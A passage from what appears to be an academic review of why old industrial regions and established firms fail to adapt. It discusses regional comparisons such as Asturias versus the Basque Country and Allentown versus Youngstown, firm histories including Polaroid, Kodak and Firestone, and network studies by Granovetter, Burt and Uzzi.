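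Valdaliso and colleagues admit that judging who led, and whether they favoured change, is partly subjective. They worked mainly from documents and existing studies. For Asturias they then interviewed ten people, including four from business and one union leader, to check roles that they had already assigned. One interviewee said that the unions had "ruled the region for decades", which may be true, but a businessman might say so even if it were not. Asturias also had a development agency, but the researchers knew how each region had turned out, and it is easy to see an agency as visionary when the region succeeded and as a token effort when it did not.

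The difference is hard to explain by money alone. The Basque government's tax powers gave it more to spend per person, but Asturias received much more European development aid on top of its coal subsidies. The Basque Country also had to cope with terrorism by the separatist group ETA. Leadership therefore seems a plausible explanation, but it depended partly on industry. Unions were powerful in Asturias largely because coal and steel employed so many people in a few large state-owned firms, so a Basque-style government might have had little chance there.

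### Allentown and Youngstown

Sean Safford's (2004) comparison of two American steel cities, Allentown in Pennsylvania and Youngstown in Ohio, relies less on judgement about who led. Manufacturing employed nearly 35% of the workforce in both places in 1975, and steel plants in both areas began closing in 1977. Allentown moved into chemicals and electronics, while Youngstown stayed with cars and steel. According to a summary of the research on the blog Shout Youngstown, *why the garden club couldn't save youngstown* (2006), average pay in the Youngstown area in the late 1990s was about the same as in 1975 after inflation. Allentown's had passed the national average in the mid-1980s.

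Safford collected the names of all officers and board members of major local organisations, including companies, banks, universities, religious groups and charities, for 1950 and 1975. Two organisations had a tie if they shared an officer or board member. In both Youngstown and Allentown, companies shared many board members with other companies, and civic groups shared many with other civic groups. But according to Shout Youngstown, mostly the same people ran both business and civic life in Youngstown, while the two groups of leaders overlapped much less in Allentown.

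The difference went back to the 19th century. One tight-knit elite controlled Youngstown's steel industry, while two rival groups, each with its own companies, grew up in Allentown. When unions began organising steelworkers in the 1930s, Youngstown's elite united against them and violent clashes broke out. People in Allentown already had contacts across class lines and found it easier to compromise.

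The overlap between business and civic leadership mattered most when the steel companies failed. If the same executives run the steelworks, the hospital board and the museum, all three lose their leaders when the steelworks closes. Safford said in a 2010 lecture, reported in Hamilton College's *Wharton Professor Provides Insight into Rise and Fall of Rust Belt Cities*, that Youngstown's civic organisations collapsed along with its steel companies. In Allentown, groups such as the Boy Scouts and a local citizens' association still brought people together. Contacts made in these groups helped create the Lehigh Valley Partnership, in which local chief executives worked on rebuilding the economy. The president of nearby Lehigh University told Safford that the fall of Bethlehem Steel had "liberated" the university to play a role of its own.

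Safford's paper *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*, which shares its title with his later book, concludes that dense networks can do harm in a crisis and that ties across social, political and economic divides matter more. This claim is more precise than Grabher's because it predicts trouble where one group fills every important position, while allowing that closely connected places can recover.

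The main rival explanation is location. Colvin (2010), in *Review of the Book Why the Garden Club Couldn’t Save Youngstown*, found Safford's argument convincing overall, but noted that Allentown is about 75 miles from New York and Philadelphia, while Youngstown is about as far from Pittsburgh and Cleveland. Few employers in the 1980s or 1990s would have found the two locations equally attractive. Much of south-eastern Pennsylvania also recovered in those years, presumably including places without Allentown's mix of boards. The New York Times' *Bethlehem, Former Steel Town* later credited the area's revival to "location, luck and local leaders".

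Some evidence supports Safford. Levine, in *Why the Garden Club Couldn’t Save Youngstown*, reports the book's finding that Allentown attracted no more outside investment than Youngstown and did better by using local money well. If being near New York had helped Allentown mainly by drawing in outside companies, it should have received more outside investment. But location could have helped in other ways, such as giving local firms richer customers nearby, so the objection still has force.

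Colvin also questions whether the network data would have led anyone to Safford's conclusion without the interviews. Someone looking only at board memberships could have taken Youngstown's denser business ties as a sign of strength.

### Textile and steel regions elsewhere in Europe

Most of the regions that geographers call locked in depended on coal or steel, so the industry itself might be the cause. In *The strength of weak lock-ins* (2007), Hassink looked for the same rigidity in Westmünsterland, a textile district north of the Ruhr in the same German state. He found that lock-in there was relatively weak and renewal relatively successful. Weak lock-in left room for new industries, and the new industries kept lock-in weak, probably because their owners had no reason to defend textiles.

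The two districts have the same state and national governments, so government structure alone cannot explain why they differed. But the feedback Hassink describes makes the textile case hard to interpret. If renewal weakens lock-in, a researcher who visits a renewed region will find little lock-in there, even if lock-in was never the obstacle to renewal.

Evenhuis (2016), in *The Political Economy of Adaptation and Resilience in Old Industrial Regions*, compared two steel regions that were in crisis in the 1970s and 1980s, South Saarland in Germany and Teesside in England. South Saarland adapted successfully, while Teesside still struggles. Evenhuis credits South Saarland's more consistent policies and sturdier local institutions, as well as Germany's federal government and cooperative style of capitalism. This explanation is closer to Goch's favourable view of cooperation in the Ruhr than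 to Grabher's critical one. Teesside's weaker institutions did not make it more adaptable, which suggests that a region can have too little organisation as well as too much.

### Hassink's five conditions

Valdaliso and colleagues take their conditions for strong lock-in from Hassink's 2010 chapter *Locked in Decline?*. These conditions are easiest to check for the two Spanish regions as they were around 1980.

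| Condition | Asturias | Basque Country |
|---|---|---|
| One industry has at least 30% of manufacturing jobs | Yes, narrowly | Depends on the definition |
| That industry needs much capital, is hard to enter or leave, and has a few large firms and influential unions | Yes | Partly |
| Regional institutions focus strongly on it | Yes | At first, then less |
| The national political system lets regional leaders influence industrial policy | Yes | Yes |
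| International bodies strongly affect policy for the industry | Yes | Yes, for steel |

Whether a region passes the 30% test depends on what counts as one industry. Coal mining was the largest industrial employer in Asturias, but it is not manufacturing. Excluding mining, energy and water, basic metals such as steel provided 30.3% of manufacturing jobs in Asturias in 1978. In the Basque Country, the largest industry was metal products, with 24%, so only Asturias passes. If basic metals and metal products count as one industry, the figures are 44% for Asturias and 39% for the Basque Country, and both pass.

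On that wider definition, the Basque Country still passed in 2018, with 35%. A region can therefore stay specialised and do well, and the size of its main industry by itself is a poor predictor. The second and third conditions distinguish the two regions better. Small and medium-sized firms made most of the Basque Country's metal products, and the government built its alliance with them. The last two conditions hardly distinguish the regions, because both were in the same country and, from 1986, in the same European Community.

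Allentown and Youngstown were both US steel cities, so they probably also met much the same economic conditions. If Safford is right, the important difference was their local institutions, which is closest to the third condition. Westmünsterland had a strong concentration of textile firms, so it may also have passed the 30% test, but textiles differ greatly from coal and steel on the second condition.

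Route 128 fits the list least well. It had dominant large firms, but Saxenian's explanation hardly involves the political conditions. The list seems to describe when political lock-in is likely. That focus makes sense because Hassink had argued in 2005 that political lock-in in particular holds back restructuring. The list is of little use for predicting whether people in a region will share a mistaken view of the market.

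### Choosing cases by their outcome

In nearly all of these studies, researchers chose the regions knowing which had recovered. This makes it too easy to find an explanation. Suppose that ten independent features of a region, such as close ties or strong unions, have no effect on recovery, and that each is present in half of all regions. Each feature then has a 1 in 4 chance of being present in the declining region and absent from the recovering one. A researcher who compares two regions on all ten features has a 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern and could be mistaken for a cause of the decline.

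The problem is worse when a theory can explain a difference in either direction. Researchers have used close ties between firms to explain both success in Silicon Valley and failure in the Ruhr. If a difference in either direction counts as support, each feature that had no effect has a 1 in 2 chance of seeming relevant.

Regions with extreme outcomes usually got them partly by luck, so comparing the best with the worst also tends to exaggerate the effect of other differences between them. Safford chose Allentown and Youngstown because they were outliers in a statistical model of wage growth that also covered 38 other regions, and Valdaliso and colleagues call their own regions "extreme cases". Such cases are still useful for seeing how a process works, because its effects are large in them.

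Safford's study has an important protection against hindsight because its board memberships date from 1950 and 1975, before the plants closed, and nobody could adjust them later to fit the result. Safford could still choose which features of the networks to emphasise. By contrast, Valdaliso and colleagues, like Grabher in the Ruhr, had to judge what leaders were like after seeing what happened.

*Searching for Silicon Valley in the Rust Belt* (Safford 2004) compared Rochester in New York State, where local leaders tried to build ties between companies, with Akron in Ohio, where the university concentrated on supplying talent to local businesses. Companies in Akron registered fewer joint patents than those in Rochester. In the 2010 lecture, Safford predicted that Rochester's connections would help it get through uncertain times and that Akron would suffer. Job and wage records since then could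 show whether this was right, though one more pair of cities would still be weak evidence. A better test would be to collect the same board data for all 40 regions in Safford's wage model and see whether the overlap between business and civic leaders in 1975 predicts later changes in wages.

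## Histories of firms whose strengths became obstacles

Regional comparisons show little of what happened inside firms, where managers decided which products to develop and which methods to keep. Histories of single companies provide some of this detail, and many trace a company's decline to what it had been best at.

### Competency traps

Firms get better results from a method as they practice it, and this can stop them from ever learning a superior one. Levitt and March (1988) called this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning*.

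Suppose a firm earns 10 each time it uses its old method. A new method earns 6 on the first use and 0.8 more on each use after that, until it reaches 14 on the eleventh use and stays there.

| Use of the new method | 1st | 3rd | 6th | 9th | 11th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method earns | 6 | 7.6 | 10 | 12.4 | 14 | 14 |
| Total gain or loss compared with the old method | −4 | −9.6 | −12 | −7.2 | 0 | +4 |

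A firm that tries the new method once and compares the results will go back to the old one. So will a firm that tries it three times, unless it notices the trend. The firm recovers its losses from switching only after 11 uses, and before then its total loss can reach 12.

A newcomer has no practice with either method. If the old method earns a beginner only 5, the newcomer picks the new one immediately and eventually earns 14, while the established firm still earns 10. This may partly explain why new entrants win most contests over radically new technology, as Macher and Richman report, even though established firms have more money and experience.

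An owner who knew that the new method would reach 14 would accept the early losses. But nobody knows on the first day whether it will reach 14 or stay at 6, and a manager whose bosses look at this year's results may not get 11 tries. Exploring new methods also slows a firm's improvement at its existing ones, as March points out in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the 1991 paper in which he simulated this choice.

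### Core rigidities

The competency trap concerns skill at one method. In 1992 the management researcher Dorothy Leonard-Barton extended the idea to everything that makes a company good at something. She used the term "core rigidity" for a strength that becomes an obstacle when the task changes. She based the concept on case studies of 20 projects to develop new products and processes at five firms, including Ford, Hewlett-Packard and Chaparral Steel, according to AcaWiki's *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, a summary of her paper.

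Leonard-Barton divided a company's capability into four parts: employees' skills, technical systems such as machines and software, management systems such as pay and promotion, and values, meaning what the company respects. A pump maker, for example, might employ superb mechanical engineers, keep decades of their designs in its software, promote people for elegant machinery, and have managers who think of electronics as something to buy from a catalogue. All of this helps it make better mechanical pumps. But if customers start asking for electronically controlled pumps, the software is of little use, the best engineers avoid a project that will not get them promoted, and the electronics specialists have little influence.

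Leonard-Barton considered values the hardest part to change because they are the least visible and the most closely tied to a company's culture. The pump maker could buy new software in a month and retrain its staff in a year or two. But no one had written down the belief that mechanical engineers matter more than electronics specialists, and the senior people who would have to change it had probably been promoted because of it. General Motors likewise found it easier to install Toyota's stop cords than to accept that workers would pull them.

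A study of twenty projects at five firms can show that the same strengths help some projects and hinder others, but not how often those strengths bring down a company. Later researchers did little to find out. According to AcaWiki, most of them cite the paper as a brief caveat, and Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, complain that later researchers ignore the paper's four-part framework. If "core rigidity" means only the bad side of a strength, people can apply the term to almost any failure after it happens.

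### Polaroid

Polaroid's history helps separate skills from beliefs, because the company learned digital imaging technology and still failed to build a business on it. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied its response to digital imaging in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. The figures here come from *Polaroid*, Davies's lecture slides summarising that study for an MIT course.

Polaroid dominated instant photography, and its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Its managers concluded from this success that ambitious research leads to great products, which create their own market, so there is little need to ask customers what they want. The company spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972. The managers also concluded that cameras exist to sell film, just as razors exist to sell blades.

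Polaroid's belief in research helped it develop digital technology. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 digital imaging took more than 40% of its research budget. Its engineers made major technical breakthroughs.

But few successful products followed. Managers who expected to profit from film had trouble seeing how to make money from a camera that didn't use it. Polaroid's PDC-2000 digital camera did not reach the market until 1996, and it cost about $3,000 to $5,000. As of 1997, established products still brought in over 90% of revenue, and digital imaging had lost $120–130 million. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001.

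Polaroid clearly did not fail for lack of technical skill, but it is less clear that its belief about film was to blame. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, in *Organizational Path Dependence*, use the same study as an example of well-practised routines, since Polaroid was organised around research and struggled to become good at developing products. Kamal Munir, a strategy researcher at Cambridge, thinks the SX-70 itself did great harm to Polaroid's organisation and strategy, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why some technical decisions are too important to leave to engineers* (2008).

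Polaroid's managers were also partly right about hardware. By 2002, Kodak had sold professional digital cameras for over ten years without making a profit on them. If Polaroid had dropped its belief about film and launched a camera in 1992, it might simply have lost money sooner.

### Rivals who watch each other

Rivals can profit from a mistaken belief that only one company holds, but if all the companies in a cluster share it, no local rival will expose it and the whole cluster may suffer.

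In 1989 Joseph Porac, Howard Thomas and Charles Baden-Fuller published a study of knitwear makers around Hawick, a town in the Scottish Borders. They found that managers counted mainly each other as competitors, although shops around the world could also buy sweaters from many other countries. The managers thought of themselves as makers of classic, high-quality knitwear and saw other firms of that kind as their competition.

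Porac and colleagues argued that such beliefs and the structure of the industry reinforce each other. Firms that see themselves as makers of classic sweaters buy similar yarn and sell through similar agents. The yarn spinners and agents then tell them about their other clients, which are mostly Scottish mills too. A manager can therefore know a lot about the mill down the road but little about an Italian firm that is winning over the same customers.

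This narrow focus may be sensible, since no manager can follow every sweater maker, and someone shopping for a cashmere cardigan may never consider a cheap acrylic one. The study is good evidence that neighbouring firms can share a view of their market, but much weaker evidence that this view harmed them.

Richard Pouder and Caron St. John (1996) turned the idea into a theory of how clusters age. They argued that firms in a fast-growing cluster are at first more innovative than firms elsewhere in the same industry. But managers increasingly judge themselves against their neighbours and copy them, and their views of the market converge, leaving shared gaps in attention that Pouder and St. John called blind spots. Eventually the cluster becomes less innovative than its scattered rivals and slower to respond to a shock from outside. Their paper is purely theoretical, but researchers can test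 its prediction by comparing clustered and scattered firms over time.

The tyre makers of Akron, Ohio, are a possible example. Goodyear, Firestone, Goodrich and General Tire were all based there when radial tyres, which the French company Michelin had developed in the 1940s, began to spread in the United States. In a radial tyre, the cords run straight across the tyre instead of diagonally. Radials lasted about twice as long as the old kind, so drivers needed only about half as many replacements, and some factories would have to close no matter which companies made the new tyres.

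Akron's executives knew about radials, and Goodrich sold an American-made radial as early as 1965. But making them required expensive new machinery, and Akron's firms mostly preferred an improved version of the old tyre that they could build with the machines they had. When carmakers began to demand radials in the 1970s, Firestone invested nearly $400 million in producing them. According to Donald Sull, who studied the company's records, Firestone adapted its old production methods when it needed new ones, and put off closing surplus factories. In 1978 it had to recall millions of its radials. The Japanese company Bridgestone bought Firestone ten years later.

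Firestone acted quickly and spent heavily, but in ways that kept its old factories and relationships in place, a pattern Sull called "the dynamics of standing still". He attributes this partly to its managers' loyalty to their workers, their towns and their customers in Detroit. A similar sense of duty helped keep the Ruhr's mines open. Such loyalty can hold a firm in place even when its managers understand the market.

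Akron itself may have contributed little to its tyre makers' poor performance. Uniroyal, another large American tyre maker, had its headquarters far from Akron and did no better. As with Detroit's and Europe's carmakers, firms in the same industry can evidently develop the same blind spot because they share customers and technology. A researcher who finds a blind spot in a cluster therefore still has to show that being close together made it worse.

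### How beliefs survive a crisis

The theory of organisational path dependence gives some reasons to doubt that a severe crisis will eventually force people to give up a mistaken belief, as many researchers assume. Sydow and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process in which an organisation's culture and habits favour some options from the start. Either a large decision or a small accident can trigger this process. Even after lock-in, people can still vary the details.

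*Organizational Path Dependence* (Schreyögg and Sydow, 2011) lists four effects that can drive path dependence. Coordination effects arise because a rule, such as common working hours, is more useful when more people follow it. Complementarity effects arise when practices work better together than separately, so replacing only one of them loses some of the benefit. Learning effects are the gains from practice that produce competency traps. Adaptive expectation effects arise when people adopt a practice because they expect others to prefer it and want to be on the winning side.

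The theory applies only to firms that had real success before their troubles began. In escalating commitment, by contrast, the project was failing from the beginning, and people keep spending on it because they do not want to admit that.

Wenzel (2015), in *Path dependence and the stabilization of strategic premises*, used path dependence theory to study funeral homes in Berlin, which thrived from the 1960s to the 1980s. Public health insurers paid families a funeral allowance, and under an unwritten code no funeral home approached another's customers. Each relied on families who came back when another relative died. The more firms respected the code, the safer it was to live off regular customers, which made the code a coordination effect. Funeral directors did not advertise prices and made most of their profit on the coffin.

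In the 1990s, discount funeral homes began to advertise low prices and later sold funerals online. The established firms' revenue fell sharply, then fell again after the allowance ended in 2004. They laid off staff, offered cheaper packages and made their websites easier to find, but they kept the same basic service. That service was based on the belief that customers knew little about funerals and did not want to pay for them.

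Wenzel conducted 25 interviews with people in or close to the trade, collected 399 newspaper articles and observed work at ten funeral homes. He found four ways the firms protected these beliefs from contrary evidence, mostly without meaning to.

Little criticism reached the funeral directors. Dissatisfied customers rarely complained, and one director admitted that "you never know who does not call". They went elsewhere the next time someone in the family died, which was usually years later.

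Funeral directors in Berlin also interpreted ambiguous news to fit what they already believed. As church traditions weakened in the city, families became freer to choose an unusual funeral. The directors could have seen this as an opportunity, but they took it as a sign that people no longer cared about funerals.

The coffins on display influenced what customers bought. One consultant described a showroom with 15 traditional coffins and one fairly modern one, which no customer would dare to choose. The director would then conclude that modern coffins do not sell.

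Finally, directors talked customers out of unusual ideas and recommended simple coffins, hoping families would remember the honest advice and return. These sales appeared to confirm that customers would not pay for more.

The last two are the most worrying because the firms produced the evidence for their own beliefs. Better market research would not help much, since the sales figures would be accurate. Only a firm that offered something different could find out whether customers wanted it.

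However, Wenzel does not establish that a better option existed. He thinks families would have paid more for individual services, and some of his interviewees agreed. But the established firms were so alike that he could not compare one that tried this with one that did not, and the success of the discounters suggests that many families wanted a cheap funeral. The study explains well how a belief can survive a crisis, but this belief may have been largely true. The firms were also spread across Berlin because their customers were, so they did not form a cluster in the usual sense.

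### When staying put makes sense

An established firm can have good reasons to delay a new product that it knows how to make. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from film, and a digital camera would earn $40 million but halve the film profits. A newcomer would gain $40 million by launching the camera, while the film company would lose $10 million overall. The film company should therefore wait until someone else is about to launch one, because then it will lose half its film profits anyway. An outsider who saw only the delay could easily conclude that the company had failed to see the importance of digital cameras.

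Vinokurova and Kapoor (2023) found that Kodak forecast as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which was about right. Their paper, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, tested the usual account that Kodak ignored digital photography until it was too late. They used company documents, financial filings and interviews with 27 people who had worked there for 24 years on average.

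Kodak also acted on the forecast. Its engineer Steve Sasson built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and in 1986 the company made the first sensor with more than a million pixels. It set up separate units for electronic photography, funded employees' start-ups and hired a chief executive from Motorola in 1993. In the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the digital camera market, but it went bankrupt in 2012.

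Digital cameras had few customers for most of this time. Kodak introduced a professional model in 1991 that cost at least $20,000, and had sold 974 by 1994. A cheaper camera that it made for Apple sold only 40,000. Kodak lost $440 million on digital products in 1997, when it had expected to break even, and worldwide sales of digital cameras did not pass one million until 1999. Meanwhile, film kept growing and stayed very profitable. Kodak had paid for years of practice with digital photography, but the higher returns depended on better batteries, printers and home computers that other companies had yet to develop.

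Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that inertia is an incomplete and inaccurate explanation of Kodak's failure. They blame the long survival of film, managers' hopes of matching film's profits, and uncertainty about when and how people would adopt digital photography. No digital product matched film's profits, so Kodak kept changing its strategy and its leaders. In a later article, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), they also question how well efforts at renewal can work when expectations are high and the future is very uncertain.

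Their evidence rules out the claim that Kodak was ignorant or did not invest, but it is weaker evidence against the influence of old beliefs. Managers decided not to sell Sasson's camera partly because they feared it would hurt film sales. In the 1970s Kodak developed an excellent photocopier but did not build the national sales force it needed, partly because copier companies rented out machines while Kodak was used to selling through dealers. Managers also expected a new business to earn as much as film did. That expectation came from the film business, much like Polaroid's belief about where profit comes from.

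Kodak seems fairly typical in having seen the change coming. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Three Traps That Stymie Reinvention*, which draws on interviews, focus groups and workshops with 1,451 people at organisations facing reinvention, reports that companies rarely fail because their leaders are naive about new technology. Many had invented the technology that nearly put them out of business. People describing their own organisations may be reluctant to call themselves naive, but Kodak's and Polaroid's patents and products support the same conclusion.

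Hindsight makes all of these cases look simpler than they were. In 1992 Kodak began selling the Photo CD, which stored film photographs on a disc at about 18 megapixels each, while Sony's electronic camera cost more and took much worse pictures. The Photo CD looks like a doomed attempt to save film only to someone who knows how quickly digital cameras later improved. To show that managers were blind, a historian needs to find evidence available at the time that should have changed their minds.

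### Firms that changed

Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller Japanese rival, faced the same collapse in film and survived. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, it spent a similar share of its sales on research as Kodak did, so research spending does not explain the difference. Fujifilm also looked for other uses for its knowledge of chemistry and expanded into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics.

Kodak also tried to diversify beyond photography. It bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, but the purchase disappointed, and in the 1990s Kodak got rid of both its drug and chemical businesses to concentrate on pictures. In Grabher's terms, it improved its adaptation to photography and gave up some of its adaptability shortly before photography changed. This comparison covers only two firms and is made in hindsight, and Kodak might have failed in drugs even if it had kept the business.

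Not all of Akron's firms ended like Firestone. Goodyear invested heavily in radials and is still an independent company based in Akron. Goodrich left the tyre business in the late 1980s and became a successful maker of aircraft parts. The two firms adapted differently, which is hard to explain if the cluster's shared beliefs determined what its firms did. But a firm can escape lock-in by leaving its region behind, and Akron lost the benefit of Goodrich's adaptation when the company moved its headquarters to North Carolina in 1999.

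Researchers' conclusions about a firm also depend on when they judge it. Macher and Richman present Motorola as an established company that responded well to new technology, but it later lost its leading position in mobile phones. Swiss watchmakers developed one of the first quartz watches in the 1960s, and then cheap quartz watches from Asia nearly destroyed their industry. They recovered partly with Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, and partly by selling mechanical watches as luxury goods. Their skill in making mechanical watches would have looked like a core rigidity in 1980, but it later became the basis of their most profitable products.

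## Studies of ties between people and firms

Explanations of lock-in in the Ruhr, Detroit and Hawick all depend on the idea that people who mostly talk to one another come to know and believe the same things. Sociologists have tested parts of this idea by recording who deals with whom and comparing people or firms in different positions in the network.

### Weak ties

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) argued that new information tends to reach people through acquaintances. He called a tie strong when two people spend a lot of time together, confide in each other, feel close and do each other favours. The stronger the tie between two people, the more their friends overlap. If Ann sees both Ben and Cal most evenings, Ben and Cal will soon meet, and since both resemble Ann, they will probably get on. Ann should therefore rarely have two close friends who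 do not know each other. Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 friendship networks, in 90% of which this pattern was less common than would be expected by chance.

A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people. If Ann is close to both Ben and Cal, then Ben and Cal know each other, so the tie between Ann and Ben is not a bridge because news can also travel between them through Cal. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend, so nearly all bridges are weak ties. Rumours reach other circles through acquaintances, because a rumour told only to close friends keeps coming back to people who have heard it.

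Granovetter surveyed 282 American men about how they got their jobs, according to Stanford University's *50 years on, Mark Granovetter’s ‘The Strength of Weak Ties’ is stronger* (2023). Of 54 who had found a job through a personal contact, about 17% saw that contact often, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely.

People have far more acquaintances than friends, so these figures do not show that an acquaintance is more useful than a friend. Suppose someone has 10 close friends and 200 acquaintances, and that friends supply 17% of job leads and acquaintances the rest. Each friend then supplies 1.7% and each acquaintance about 0.4%. Gee, Jones and Burke (2017) found this pattern among six million Facebook users. Most people who got help got it through one of their many weak ties, but a single strong tie was more valuable than a single weak one.

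Ambitious people may collect acquaintances and change jobs often without the first causing the second. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with experiments on LinkedIn. Over five years, the company had randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million users, so chance decided who was offered more weak ties. Weak ties led to more job changes, but moderately weak ties had a larger effect than ties between people with almost no contacts in common. In less digital industries, strong ties led to more job changes than weak ones.

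This is strong evidence about jobs, but a warning that steel demand will never recover is harder to pass on and understand than news of a job vacancy. Someone who hears the warning from an acquaintance may also not believe it.

### Closure and structural holes

The sociologist James Coleman (1988) made the case for network closure, in which a person's contacts also know one another. One of his examples was New York's wholesale diamond trade, where one merchant would hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, without insurance. The merchants were connected by family, neighbourhood and religion, and anyone who swapped a good stone for a poor one risked losing those ties. Closure makes trust reasonable because people who can punish cheating will hear about it.

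Ronald Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, argues for the value of having contacts who do not know one another. He calls the gap between two poorly connected groups a structural hole. A person with ties to both groups can act as a broker, most simply by telling each group what the other needs. A broker can also carry a practice from one group to the other or combine ideas from both.

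A network of seven people shows the difference. Ann, Ben and Cal all know one another, and so do Dee, Eve and Fay. Gil knows Ann and Dee, and there are no other ties.

Ben and Gil have two contacts each, but Ben's contacts know each other and Gil's do not. If Eve learns of a new supplier, the news takes two conversations to reach Gil and four to reach Ben, and it reaches Ben only if Gil passes it on. But Ben's position is better for trust. If Ben breaks a promise to Cal, Cal can warn Ann, and both can stop dealing with him. If Gil breaks a promise to Ann, she can warn Dee only through Gil.

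Burt measures this with an index called network constraint, which is high when a person's contacts are few or closely connected. To calculate it, he takes the share of a person's time that goes, directly or indirectly, to each contact, squares each share and adds the squares. Gil splits his time equally between Ann and Dee, so his score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Ben splits his time equally between Ann and Cal, but Cal spends half of his own time with Ann, which adds 0.25 to Ann's share of Ben's time and makes it 0.75. If we count only time spent within their trio, Cal's share is also 0.75, so Ben's score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Burt then rescales the scores so that the maximum is 100.

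### Managers' ideas in an electronics company

Burt tested the hypothesis on the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies in 2001. In a web survey, he asked each manager what one change would most improve the supply chain, whom they had discussed it with, and whom they usually talked to about their work. The managers proposed 455 ideas. Two senior managers rated each idea's potential value from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was.

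| Manager's network constraint | Average rating | Ideas dismissed by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Low (11–45) | 2.4 | 14% |
| Middle (46–71) | 1.7 | 37% |
| High (72–100) | 1.5 | 43% |

Senior managers' ideas were rated higher, but this difference disappeared once Burt controlled for their networks. Education and age made no difference either. Pay and promotion followed a similar pattern. After adjusting for age, a manager with very low constraint had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise the next year, compared with 28% for one with the highest constraint.

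The relationship is clear but modest, since all the factors Burt measured, including networks, explained only about 15% of the variation in the ratings. Both judges ran large business units, so they may also have preferred ideas that crossed units, which brokers were best placed to offer. One judge refused to rate ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". An idea about loading budgets into a particular purchasing system got one of the lowest scores, and Burt concedes that nobody could judge it without knowing the system. Some dismissed ideas may have been good ones that only a specialist would recognise.

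Cause and effect are harder to separate. People who are curious enough to have good ideas may also seek out colleagues in other units, and those colleagues may seek them out. The survey also counted anyone with whom a manager had discussed the idea as part of the manager's network, so an idea worth discussing could itself make the network look larger. Burt partly rules out general ability as an explanation. Among 114 managers who had completed a company leadership course, grades did not predict the value of their ideas once he took their networks into account. But grades are a poor measure of curiosity. To rule out reverse causation, researchers have to assign network positions at random, as they do in laboratory tests.

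The company also stayed divided, although it rewarded people who crossed its divisions. Among its 89 most senior supply-chain managers, only 15 of 514 working ties directly connected two business units. One manager favored adaptation at the expense of adaptability within his own team. He told Burt that he did not want his people to think about alternatives at all, because they would spend two weeks learning that the existing method was 90% as good and he would fall behind schedule.

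Good ideas mostly did not spread far, and managers usually discussed them with the colleagues they knew best. Ten months later, Burt asked the new head of the supply chain about 100 of the leading ideas, and only 16 of the managers behind them had visibly tried to win support. If regions are similar, a few well-connected people may see that the main industry is in trouble without changing what anyone else does.

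### Dress contractors in New York

Brian Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, studied ties between firms in New York's dress industry, where manufacturers send sewing to small contractors. Contracting businesses are cheap to open and there are many of them, so in textbook economics, manufacturers would shop around for the lowest price.

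Uzzi interviewed 43 people at 23 clothing firms and found that they distinguished sharply between ordinary market dealings and close relationships. Close partners trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together. For example, a factory that knew a manufacturer's style would notice a faulty pattern while sewing the garment, whereas a new factory would just sew it. One manufacturer that was moving all its production to Asia warned its close contractors nine months ahead and did not tell the others, even though the warning risked lowering the quality of the close contractors' remaining work.

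Uzzi then used union records to see which contractors survived 1991. Of the 484, 125 failed. He measured the closeness of a contractor's ties by squaring each customer's share of its work and adding the results. A contractor that sends 40%, 50% and 10% of its output to three manufacturers scores 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and one that works for a single manufacturer scores 1. The predicted risk of failure fell from 27% for contractors whose work was most spread out among customers to 14% for those whose work was most concentrated. Uzzi found no point at which a contractor's own close ties began to raise this risk.

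Harm appeared instead in how the manufacturers divided their work among contractors. Uzzi calculated the same index for each manufacturer and averaged it across the manufacturers each contractor worked for. His estimates imply that the risk of failure was lowest at an average of about 0.26, roughly the score of a manufacturer that divides its work equally among four contractors. The odds of failure were about twice as high where manufacturers spread their work most widely, and about three times as high where they concentrated it most. Contractors did best when they had close ties to manufacturers that had both close and casual ties.

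Uzzi's explanation is that firms can become over-embedded, dealing so much with the same partners that little new information comes in. Obligation may lead them to help partners beyond their means, and resentment can do as much harm as loyalty. One chief executive said that a close partner who felt cheated would "stay in business just long enough to get even". Uzzi (1997) adds that close ties beyond a threshold also leave firms exposed to sudden shocks. A contractor whose only customer moves to Asia loses all its work, even with nine months' warning.

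The evidence that too much closeness does harm is weaker than the evidence that closeness helps. The curve is statistically significant under the one-sided test Uzzi used, but in his full model it would narrowly miss significance under the stricter and more usual two-sided test. Uzzi also accepts that the records do not establish which way causation runs. Manufacturers may give large, steady orders to contractors they already expect to survive, and a contractor that has lost its main customer may take small jobs from anyone.

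A single year is also too short to test for lock-in. Survival in 1991 mostly depended on doing the existing work well, and the Ruhr's suppliers would probably have passed the same test in 1955.

### How different partners should be

The Dutch economist Bart Nooteboom used the term "cognitive distance" for how differently two people or firms see and understand the world. Partners who think alike understand each other easily but have little to teach each other. As the distance grows, they can offer each other more new ideas but understand less of what the other offers.

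Suppose a partner has 100 useful ideas. If 10 are new to you and you can understand 90% of those, you learn 9. If 50 are new and you understand half of them, you learn 25. If 90 are new but you understand only 10% of them, you learn 9 again. The best partner is somewhere in the middle, though exactly where depends on how quickly your understanding falls as more of the ideas are new.

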